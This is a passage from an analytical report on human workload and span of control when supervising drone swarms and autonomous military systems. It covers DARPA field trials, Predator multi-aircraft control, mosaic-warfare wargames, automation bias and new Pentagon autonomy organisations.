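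Positioning robots precisely was also slow. To deal with some tags, a commander had to place a ground robot within about 60 centimetres of the expected spot, using satellite positions that could be off by 5 metres.

Conversation also added to the workload. One commander found it hard when a colleague switched quickly between asking for information and asking for new orders for the swarm. A person in a headset has to stop, work out what the colleague wants, and then find their place in the virtual town again.

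The third problem was that the vehicle positions on the display fell half a minute or more behind when the network slowed down. The commander kept sending out vehicles without knowing where the others were, and later said, "We were flying blind." The workload estimates don't measure whether the orders given at these times were good.

### What the workload results leave open

Both commanders had worked on the system since 2017 and used it for three to eight hours a week. Soldiers with a few days' training might find the same job much harder, and two people are too few to show how much operators differ. The researchers also modelled visual workload instead of measuring it.

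The printed tags made the commander's job easier. Once a camera had read a tag, the software could look up its meaning, so the commander seldom had to judge whether a shape in a picture was a weapon. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more recognition errors could raise the commander's workload. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the network could not carry much of it. The commanders therefore did not have to interpret live video, the task that limited operators to two or three drones in the experiments by Porat and others.

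Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but did not compare performance across different numbers of vehicles, such as 50 and 100. They measured the commanders' workload, and the only evidence of their performance is the study's general account of the missions.

The commanders also had help. A team member told them which parts of the plan to start and which buildings to survey, and someone else looked after the software that assigned the vehicles. Safety staff stood around the town, and others changed batteries by hand or walked through the launch area as the "medic". The experimenter relayed radio messages to and from the commander. Adams and colleagues describe these jobs but don't say how many people did them in total.

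### The second team: 174 vehicles and 13 or 14 people

The other team, led by Northrop Grumman, reports in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) that one operator controlled 174 real vehicles at the same exercise, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator used a laptop and a mouse to sketch areas and routes on a map.

One opening plan took nine orders and 14 sketched markings. Fixed-wing drones scanned the whole town. A minute later, quadcopters began searching three smaller areas, and a minute after that, ground robots set off along two routes. In one run with 100 vehicles, the swarm found about 600 tags in the first 20 minutes.

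The operator supervised many vehicles, but their task was limited. The ground robots couldn't steer accurately enough to enter buildings, so the team took part mainly in the first phase of the mission, spreading out and gathering information. The operator sometimes had no useful order to give, and vehicles stood idle. The trial shows that one person can launch and direct a very large search. A fight over the buildings would have needed more kinds of orders and closer coordination between vehicles.

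The team divided the human work as follows:

| Role | People | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | 1 | Decided what the swarm should do, without giving it orders directly |
| Swarm operator | 1 | Turned those decisions into orders |
| Health engineer | 1 | Watched the network and the vehicles, and dealt with faults |
| Field operations officer | 1 | Ran the launch area and was responsible for safety |
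| Field support | 8 or 9 | Placed, recovered and repaired vehicles, and kept watch |
| Network engineer | 1 | Helped with the radio network |

That makes 13 or 14 people, or about 12 or 13 vehicles per person. Taranta and colleagues write that a soldier could go from controlling one vehicle to more than 150, but that figure includes only the operator. The operator could also ask the health engineer to take over individual vehicles, which spared the operator some of the most time-consuming work.

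Taranta and colleagues say they chose these roles over several exercises by learning how much one person could handle without being overloaded. This experience is useful but is not a measurement of workload, and they leave a full user study for later. They also describe an earlier project, under the same DARPA manager, in which two people controlled 50 drones.

### One pilot for four Predators

The US Air Force tried a much smaller ratio on combat missions. A Predator normally had its own pilot and sensor operator, who worked the camera. In September 2005, testers used a new control station to let one pilot control first two and then four Predators over southern Nevada, according to the Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*.

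The system entered service in March 2006, and its first combat sortie supported the war in Iraq. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) describes the pilot concentrating on one aircraft while the other three stayed near stationary targets. By July, pilots in training had worked up to three aircraft, and their squadron expected to reach four by January 2007.

One pilot flew all four Predators, but each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, so the crew at the controls fell from eight to five, a cut of three eighths. If each aircraft also kept its usual intelligence coordinator, the total fell from 12 to nine, a cut of a quarter. The wider organisation would have shrunk by an even smaller proportion, since Air Combat Command's *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)* lists about 55 people for a deployed system of four aircraft working around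 the clock.

The officer in charge of the tests said the pilots were impressed with the station and the awareness it gave them. That is an opinion from inside the programme, and the announcements include no measurements of the pilots' performance.

The system did not become normal practice. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, said the service still flew one Predator with one crew from each ground station (SatNews, 2009). He called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating" and wanted to change it. Ten years later, a manager at General Atomics, which makes the Predator, told Host (2019) that the Air Force had not adopted the company's earlier multi-aircraft system. The published account does not give a reason.

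In their thesis, *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, Air Force students McGrogan and Schneider (2011) built a computer model of a Predator pilot's work and checked it with serving pilots. They set 60 as the workload score above which a pilot's performance might suffer over a long period. On quiet missions with one or two aircraft, the simulated pilot stayed below 25 for 91 percent of the time and never reached 60. With four aircraft, also on quiet missions, the pilot was above 60 for 21 percent of the time. When something happened that needed a quick response, the score regularly went over 100, because tasks overlapped and the pilot had to talk to more people.

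This is a model's prediction, so it doesn't show that real pilots failed. Its scores are on a different scale from OFFSET's, so the two can't be compared directly. But the prediction fits the way the Air Force used the system, with three of the four aircraft doing very little.

General Atomics designed the successor with that limit in mind and demonstrated it with Reapers in August 2019. Host reports that it lets one pilot control several aircraft in transit or on routine surveillance. According to the company's account in UAS Vision, a separate crew with its own ground station takes over any aircraft that gets a strike mission or a more demanding search.

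The saving then depends on how many crews have to stand by. If one pilot supervises three aircraft, and each independently needs its own crew 10 percent of the time, at least one will need a crew 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³). Two or more will need crews at once less than 3 percent of the time, so a single reserve crew would usually be enough. In a battle, these needs would not be independent. All three aircraft could need a crew in the same ten minutes, and each new crew would have to learn the situation before it could help.

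### The single supervisor underground

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, had stricter rules about who could help. Teams sent robots into tunnels, caves and underground buildings to find objects and report their locations. Once the robots had entered the course, only one person per team, the Human Supervisor, could communicate with them. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) says the rule was meant to reduce human intervention and push teams towards more autonomy. The rule also prevented a second person from taking over a robot in trouble, as OFFSET's health engineer could.

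The supervisor of MARBLE, a team led by the University of Colorado, had four robots in the final. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's system, in which the supervisor could give a robot a destination, stop it, send it home or have it drop a radio relay. The supervisor also checked the robots' reports of objects and could correct them before submitting them to the judges.

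*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) gives a timeline of the 60-minute final run. The supervisor drove robots by remote control nine times, four to launch them and five to help them later. The supervisor gave only two other kinds of order, telling one robot to drop two relays and telling another three times to return home while also steering it through fog. The supervisor spent the rest of the hour watching video from two of the robots and handling their reports, and in the last five minutes searched stored pictures for objects the robots had missed.

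Five rescues in an hour is not many for four robots, but the team considered them crucial to its result. The number may be low partly because robots underground are often out of radio contact, and a supervisor can't help one that gets stuck beyond the last relay. With more robots, the supervisor might not have had time for all the rescues or for checking the pictures at the end.

Other teams came to similar conclusions about how to use their supervisor. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports that the Australian team CSIRO Data61 did best when the robots divided tasks among themselves under the supervisor's direction. The CERBERUS supervisor used separate computers for different robots in the early rounds, but the team moved everything onto one computer before the final. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) explains that Team CoSTAR designed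 its interface to reduce switching between programs and avoid overwhelming the supervisor.

The competition scored each team's robots and supervisor together, so its results don't isolate the supervisor's performance. But MARBLE's timeline records what one supervisor did throughout a run, with no colleague allowed to step in, and few of the other field trials provide as clear a record.

### Strike drones, armoured vehicles and fighter pilots

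CODE, another DARPA programme, developed drones that could work together when jamming cut them off from their operator. In 2018 DARPA reported tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona with up to six real drones and 24 virtual ones. A human mission commander gave them objectives, and the drones divided up the searching and the simulated attacks. When communications failed, they continued with the plan they had. The tests are useful evidence about autonomy but limited evidence of how much one commander can handle, because most of the drones were virtual and DARPA's announcement described what the drones did without covering how busy the commander was or who else was working on the flights.

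The US Army's robotic combat vehicles needed far more people. For its first large experiment with soldiers, at Fort Carson in Colorado in 2020, the Army planned to use four robotic vehicles controlled from two modified Bradley armoured vehicles. Each Bradley had a driver, a gunner and four soldiers in the back who operated two robots. That makes 12 people for four robots, including two operators for each robot. The Army wanted the soldiers' views on whether the idea was practical, rather than measurements of their performance. Using two operators per robot is consistent with the border patrol experiment described earlier, in which one person did worse than two.

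Fighter pilots have even less attention to spare, because they must also fly their own aircraft. In July 2025 the US Air Force announced that an F-16C and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in an air combat exercise in Florida. That October, the pilot of an F-22 used a tablet to direct one MQ-20 drone over Nevada. An F-22 pilot flies alone and can't hand drones over to a second crew member, as an F-15E pilot can.

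Computer modelling suggests that a pilot could direct up to three drones in a fight against four enemy aircraft, provided the drones do most of the work themselves. In the model, workload peaked when radio traffic was heavy, and combat could delay the pilot's communications. The 2025 flights, which used no more than two drones per fighter, show that the equipment works and that a pilot can give the orders. The announcements of these flights, like the November 2026 announcement about the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, claimed success but did not report workload or errors.

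### Drone deliveries

Commercial drone delivery provides the closest thing to evidence from routine use. In the United States, companies such as Wing and Zipline fly under permissions from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that allow one remote pilot to supervise several drones at once. The drones follow their routes by themselves, and nobody has to search their video for targets, so the pilot's job is similar to the health checks that gave some of the highest numbers in the experiments. Other people load the parcels and maintain the drones. The permitted ratio reflects the FAA's judgement that the risk is acceptable, not a measurement of how many drones a pilot can handle. A long run of safe deliveries shows that the arrangement works on ordinary days, but it is much weaker evidence of what a pilot would do if a storm or a network failure affected every drone at the same time.

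### Counting everyone

The next table compares the people and the evidence in the military and DARPA trials.

| Trial | Vehicles | People at the controls | Other people | Evidence about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET, first team, visitors' day | 91 real, later 30 virtual | 1 | Several roles, no total | Measured workload, partly modelled |
| OFFSET, second team | 174 real | 1 | 12 or 13 | The team's own account |
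| Predators, 2006 | 4 planned, 3 reached by July | 1 pilot and a sensor operator for each aircraft | Intelligence and ground staff | Officers' opinions |
| Subterranean Challenge, MARBLE | 4 real | 1 | None in contact with the robots | A log of interventions |
| CODE | Up to 6 real and 24 virtual | 1 commander | Not stated | DARPA's announcement |
| Army robotic vehicles | 4 real | 8 | 4 | Soldiers' views |
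| Fighters with Valkyries | 2 per fighter | The fighter's crew | Not stated | The Air Force's announcement |

Some of the extra people were there only because these were trials. For example, OFFSET needed safety staff all over the town. Taranta and colleagues think the field operations officer's job existed partly because of the exercise, and they expect the need for field support to fall as the technology improves.

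Other jobs, such as changing batteries, grow with the number of drones however good the operator's interface is. If each battery lasts 15 minutes, keeping 80 drones in the air would require 320 battery changes an hour. At one minute each, that would occupy more than five people full time.

At Fort Campbell, the second team tested a trailer that could take over some of this work. It stored and charged drones and moved them to and from two launch pads on its roof. Taranta and colleagues found that it suited small numbers of drones or launches one after another, because in a mass launch the drones would have to queue for the pads. A force that wanted to launch 80 drones at once would need many such trailers, or people to lay the drones out by hand.

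## What does the evidence imply for commanders of mosaic forces?

The people in these field trials directed vehicles that someone had already chosen and laid out. The commander of a mosaic force would instead set tasks and let software decide which of many small, mostly uncrewed units should carry them out together. The research on operators is relevant to that job, but not all of it transfers easily.

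### From jigsaw pieces to tiles

DARPA first described mosaic warfare publicly in *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for "Mosaic Warfare"* (2017). The agency argued that stealth aircraft, satellites and precision weapons give the United States less of an advantage than before, because other countries can buy similar technology. An aircraft designed to do a whole job by itself is also a serious loss if the enemy shoots it down. DARPA proposed spreading the work over cheaper systems that a force could combine in many ways, so that it could lose some and still complete the mission.

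Tom Burns, who ran the DARPA office responsible, compared existing weapons to jigsaw pieces, each made for one place in one picture. The parts of a mosaic force would be more like tiles. *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) gives the example of four F-16s that meet four enemy fighters and send four cheap drones ahead, each with different sensors or weapons. The commander picks the units, positions them, calls plays, and can send in replacements when the enemy destroys a unit. IMPACT's operators also called plays, but they had a fixed set of 12 vehicles, while the set in a mosaic force would keep changing.

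### One task, from order to execution

Clark and colleagues describe how the command process would work. Suppose a commander wants to disable a coastal radar before dawn. The commander enters the task into a computer, along with its location, timing, priority and acceptable risk, and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The software lists the units it can currently reach, and the commander chooses which of them it may use, perhaps holding back a destroyer and offering everything else.

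The software then requests bids from the units, and each replies with data such as its distance from the radar, its abilities and its condition. This is similar to how a ride-hailing app matches a passenger with a suitable driver. A nearby drone with a jammer might make a good bid, while a boat with missiles might make a poor one because it is low on fuel. The software tests combinations of units in a simulation and proposes one or more plans, each with the units to use, their tactics and their movements.

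The commander checks that a plan fits the strategy, then approves it or changes the task and runs the software again. The units receive their orders and set off. If the enemy jams their links, they stay coordinated by using their own sensors and predicting what the other units are doing. They report when they finish, when they can't finish, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about, such as an unexpected enemy force arriving.

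This is management by consent, applied to a whole plan. But a mosaic force is supposed to recombine during an operation. If the enemy shoots down the jamming drone and the software sends a second missile instead, the force is no longer following exactly the plan the commander approved. Someone has to decide in advance which substitutions need new approval. Requiring approval for every substitution would bring back much of the delay the software is meant to remove.

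The software would also help determine who commands what. Under an older concept, network-centric warfare, planners chose a command structure and then tried to build a communications network to support it. Clark and colleagues would have commanders control whichever units they can reach, with software dividing a large force into cells, each with its own commander. They expect this to keep each commander's span of control, the number of units one person directs, manageable. They also write that having to review the plans naturally limits how many tasks a commander can manage, but they don't estimate that limit.

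### What the wargames tested

Clark and colleagues ran three wargames for a DARPA-sponsored study at their think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. The games were set in about 2035. In the hardest one, an American force had to attack radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. A Traditional team planned much as US forces do today. A Mosaic team, whose force had about the same total capability, had a command cell and three planning cells. Each planning cell had a third of the small units and was offered three plans per turn by a simple stand-in for the control software.

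| What Clark and colleagues expected | What happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People can trust plans made by software | They quickly accepted most of them | The software was highly simplified, and people couldn't write their own plans |
| A mosaic force will confuse the enemy | Its units could combine in many more ways | The enemy followed a script |
| Commanders can do more at once | The Mosaic team carried out more simultaneous actions | It had more people |
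| Commanders will decide faster | Planning times were shorter and more consistent | The Traditional team had no comparable software |
| Commanders can carry out their strategy better | Only the Mosaic team achieved its aim in the third game | The games assumed that the technology and supply problems had been solved |

Clark and colleagues report no measure of human workload. They recorded planning times, actions and losses, but none of these is a substitute for measuring workload. A short planning time could mean that the job was easy or that people didn't check the plan.

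Clark and colleagues acknowledge that participants tended to accept the proposed combinations and tactics without much question, and attribute this to the software's simplicity. When participants did ask how an unfamiliar combination would work, the software couldn't always explain it. When choosing a plan, teams focused on the single score the software gave each one, although that score was not a true measure of what the force could do. Clark and colleagues treat the quick acceptance as a sign of trust, but it could also be automation bias. Telling the two apart would require including some deliberately bad plans to see whether participants reject them.

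The games also can't show how large a force one person can command, because no individual ran the whole Mosaic force. The Traditional team's experience suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on software. In the third game, returning members of that team let ship and aircraft crews work out their own tactics, which narrowed the gap in the number of simultaneous actions. But as losses mounted and tactics needed more thought, the team took so long to plan its fifth turn that it had no time for a sixth.

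RAND's *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* models mosaic warfare as a game in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields. In the game, the mosaic force could exploit imbalances in a force made of fewer, more capable units. RAND recommends more realistic versions of the game. The results show how well a divided force can perform if someone allocates it sensibly, but not whether a busy commander could do so.

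### Three to six brains

Armies worried about span of control long before they had drones. In 1921 the British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote that an average person can effectively direct three to six others. He thought the number should be closer to three at the top of an organisation and six at the bottom, because people with smaller responsibilities need less of their superior's attention. He described a politician in charge of munitions who gave 17 subordinates direct access to himself and nearly died of overwork.

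The management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to explain the limit in a chapter of *Papers on the Science of Administration*, a collection by Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937). He counted the relationships that a superior has to keep in mind. With four subordinates, there are four direct relationships. Each subordinate also has a relationship with the other three, which makes 4 × 3 = 12. Finally, the superior may deal with any subordinate in the presence of one or more of the others. The other three can form seven different groups, which adds 4 × 7 = 28. The total is 44. For n subordinates, the formula is

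relationships = n × (2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1).

Adding a fifth subordinate raises the number of relationships from 44 to 100, a 127 percent increase for 25 percent more subordinates. With 12 subordinates, there are 24,708 relationships. Graicunas concluded that a superior should have at most five direct subordinates, and probably only four.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is weak evidence for a limit of four or five. Most of these relationships need no attention on a given day, and Graicunas assumed how many a person can watch rather than measuring it. He also made a more useful exception, accepting that a superior can direct more people if their work rarely overlaps. The general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. Drone research makes the same distinction between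 independent and coordinated vehicles.

Similar numbers are still in use. FEMA's *ICS Feature*, training material from the US emergency management agency, recommends three to seven subordinates per supervisor and ideally no more than five. Military writers have suggested two to five units for a tactical commander, although the number is much higher if it includes supporting units and staff.

Under *ADP 6-0* (2019), the US Army's doctrine on command and control, commanders should delegate authority in proportion to their trust in a subordinate's abilities, and then supervise only as much as success requires. This is harder to apply to a mosaic force, because a commander can get to know a company captain over months of training but might have a particular combination of drones for only one morning.

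### Do software subordinates relax the limit?

Software can take over many of the relationships that Graicunas counted. Among 40 drones, for example, there are 780 pairs that could collide, but software can keep them apart without the commander having to think about any of them. Drones also don't compete for a superior's approval. The number of units can therefore rise far above six, as the OFFSET swarms showed.

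But the commander's tasks can still interfere with each other. One attack may need a jammer that another is using, or may alert the enemy to an attack planned elsewhere. Five tasks form 10 pairs that could conflict, and ten tasks form 45. Software can detect that two tasks need the same jammer, but it may not detect that destroying a bridge this morning will block a withdrawal the commander is considering for tomorrow.

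Software therefore seems to shift the limit on a commander from the number of units to the number of tasks. But mosaic warfare is meant to let commanders carry out more tasks at once, and those tasks could easily use up the attention that the software frees.

*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* examines where in a hierarchy the widest spans should be, using a mathematical model that minimises the combined cost of wages and slow decisions. The optimal spans are wider at lower levels, as Hamilton also favoured. But the difference shrinks as time becomes more important relative to wages, and disappears if wages don't count at all. The model isn't specifically about armies, but it is a reason to be careful about giving the most junior commanders the widest spans when speed is the priority.

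### Which findings carry over?

Only one of the findings below comes from people doing something like a mosaic commander's job, and they were using a mock-up. The others come from operators.

| Finding | How well it applies to mosaic commanders |
|---|---|
| People readily accept plans made by software | Direct evidence, from the wargames |
| The number of decisions matters more than the number of platforms | Reasonable extension |
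| Rare failures are the hardest to catch | Reasonable extension |
| Unnoticed problems cause most of the delay | Conjecture |
| Changes to the force create work of their own | Conjecture |

The finding about decisions requires the least extrapolation to mosaic forces. OFFSET's commanders gave orders to groups, and the number of vehicles poorly predicted their workload when the network failed. A mosaic commander would also give group orders, and software would pick the vehicles. But a simple count of decisions would also be misleading, because decisions vary in difficulty. Approving a survey of an empty building takes less thought than approving an attack near a hospital.

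As the routing experiments and the Patriot incidents showed, people can miss errors in software they have learned to trust. Cummings and colleagues also cite a 1994 study by Layton and others, in which airline pilots accepted computer-generated flight plans that were significantly worse than they could have been. A mosaic commander would have the same difficulty. Suppose one plan in 50 has a serious flaw and a proper check takes 20 minutes. The commander would spend about 17 hours checking for each bad plan found. If better software reduced the rate to one in 500, finding each bad plan would take about 167 hours, and few people would keep checking carefully for that long.

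Commanders may check more carefully than most participants in experiments because they have to answer for the result. Cummings and colleagues cite a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people who had to justify their decisions showed less automation bias and performed better. However, people tend to feel less responsible when they work in a group, and Cummings and colleagues suspect that people can come to treat a computer as another group member who shares the blame.

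Commanders can overlook problems, as the operators in the four-drone experiment did. *ADP 6-0* warns that a series of separate decisions can raise the overall risk without the commander realising it, although a subordinate may see it clearly. The Army's remedy is constant dialogue, in which it expects subordinates to speak up. An uncrewed unit, however, might report only the conditions that someone specified in advance. Mosaic commanders would therefore probably miss some important problems. It is conjecture that missed problems would cause most of their delays, because delays in a headquarters have many other causes, such as waiting for intelligence or a superior's permission.

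The evidence on changes to the force is the weakest, because it comes from Hunt and colleagues' short clips of simulated swarms. A mosaic force would also change in its drones' roles, not only in size. Clark and colleagues imagine drones that can switch between acting as sensors, decoys and communications relays during an operation. A commander who thinks of a drone as a decoy might send it into danger after it has become the only relay. Keeping track of such changes could be a lot of work, but well-designed software might handle most of them without involving the commander.

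### How a commander's job differs from an operator's

Most operators in the experiments worked alone, while commanders usually have a staff. *ADP 6-0* states that commanders need support even at the lowest levels. A staff officer can notice a stray unit while the commander is thinking about something else. But Clark and colleagues want software to let very junior leaders command cells with minimal staff. These leaders would be in much the same position as the lone operators, so the findings may apply better to them than to a general.

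A staff can also fail to pass on what it knows. In 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Cummings and colleagues report that the crew of a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the fighter pilots never learned that a friendly mission was due there. Supervising people who supervise machines is also difficult because a superior who sees someone typing can't tell how well the work is going and, if the result is poor, may not know whether the person or the software was at fault.

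Commanders also work over longer periods. The longest laboratory sessions described earlier lasted four hours, but a single turn in the wargames represented two to six hours, and the scenarios covered up to a month. A commander with several hours to decide can ask questions and get a second opinion, but it is hard to know when to stop. Waiting for another satellite picture may reduce uncertainty, but the units may have moved or lost contact by the time it arrives. Cummings and colleagues use the term "stopping rule" for a person's criterion for accepting a plan as good enough, and note that researchers know little about how people apply one when new information keeps coming in.

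An enemy will also try to make the commander's job harder. CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020), from another Washington think tank, predicts that wars between major powers will include concerted attacks on the systems that hold each side's forces together. An enemy can choose to cause problems all at once, whereas in most experiments they arose at random or according to a script.

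Suppose a commander must handle 12 problems in an hour, each taking four minutes. If they arrive five minutes apart, none waits. If all 12 arrive together, they wait 22 minutes on average, and the last waits 44. The commander is busy for 48 minutes of the hour in both cases, so utilization is the same. Mosaic warfare is meant to confront enemy commanders with many problems at once, and they could try to do the same in return. The wargames didn't test this, because they had no live opponent.

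Finally, a commander has to judge whether a task is still worth doing, as well as whether it is on track. An operator checks whether a drone is on its way to the radar, but a commander also has to ask whether destroying the radar still helps now that the ships it was threatening have turned back. Clark and colleagues leave such choices to people. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, published by the US Marine Corps University, similarly argues that autonomous technology will change how forces observe, orient and act, but that decisions will still require a human "on the loop". Experiments that score operators on targets found or drones lost provide little evidence about how well people make these judgements when they are busy.

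### Does machine control lighten the load or hide it?

Clark and colleagues argue that commanders and their staffs would struggle to manage so many small units without software. Software can compare far more combinations than a human staff and leaves the commander free to think about strategy. In the wargames, participants considered the software's plans about 85 percent complete and spent their time adjusting them, while the Traditional team had to build its plans from scratch.

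But the games demonstrated faster planning with more people, not a lighter load for each person. Clark and colleagues suggest that better planning tools might have made the Traditional team faster too. If each plan takes half as long but a commander takes on twice as many, the commander is as busy as before and has less time to consider each one.

Sceptics can cite a warning that Cummings and colleagues gave about network-centric warfare in about 2005, well before DARPA proposed the mosaic version. They said that forces sharing more information would need more automation, which would bring the problems of overtrust and lost awareness described earlier. If a mosaic force's control software failed while managing five tasks, the commander could suddenly have to take over its work, with dozens of units in combinations that no person had chosen and no staff who had worked out the plan. By contrast,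 a destroyer captain who loses contact with headquarters still has a crew and the ship's own sensors and weapons.

Proponents have a good answer to part of this. The cells would be separate, the units would be cheap enough to lose, and they could continue their current tasks without the commander. Clark and colleagues would also introduce the software as an adviser. Commanders would check its recommendations closely at first and rely on it more as it proved reliable. Conventional planning can also break down under pressure, as the Traditional team found in its fifth turn.

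This answer is convincing for a lost drone or a broken link, but less so for a bad plan. Cells that use the same software could all make the same mistake, and a long record of success leads people to stop checking. The most likely result is a lighter workload on ordinary days and a heavier one when the software fails. That would fit the lumberjack model described earlier, although this is an inference from other kinds of work.

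### What the organisations created in 2026 have addressed

The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo of 29 June, put one official in charge of most of the Pentagon's programmes for uncrewed systems. This manager oversees buying, technical standards, safety certification and testing, and can block a system from being fielded. The portfolio includes software for autonomy and swarms.

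The memo does not set a ratio of vehicles to operators or a limit on workload. Its staffing instructions concern the manager's own office, which must quickly hire people for a list of functions such as contracting, legal affairs and travel, but not human factors. The manager has no authority over the operational use of forces, and so cannot set a combat commander's span of control. However, the manager could require evidence about operator workload as part of safety certification or testing.

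*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September and said that each military department would introduce new occupational specialties for autonomy, to give people who work with these systems a career path. This could help build the expertise that Hawley found missing among Patriot crews, which is hard to gain if people change jobs every few years.

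Under a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the services were due to receive instructions on robotics career fields by 4 December. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October. Neither article mentions how many units one person would supervise or how many staff would assist that person.
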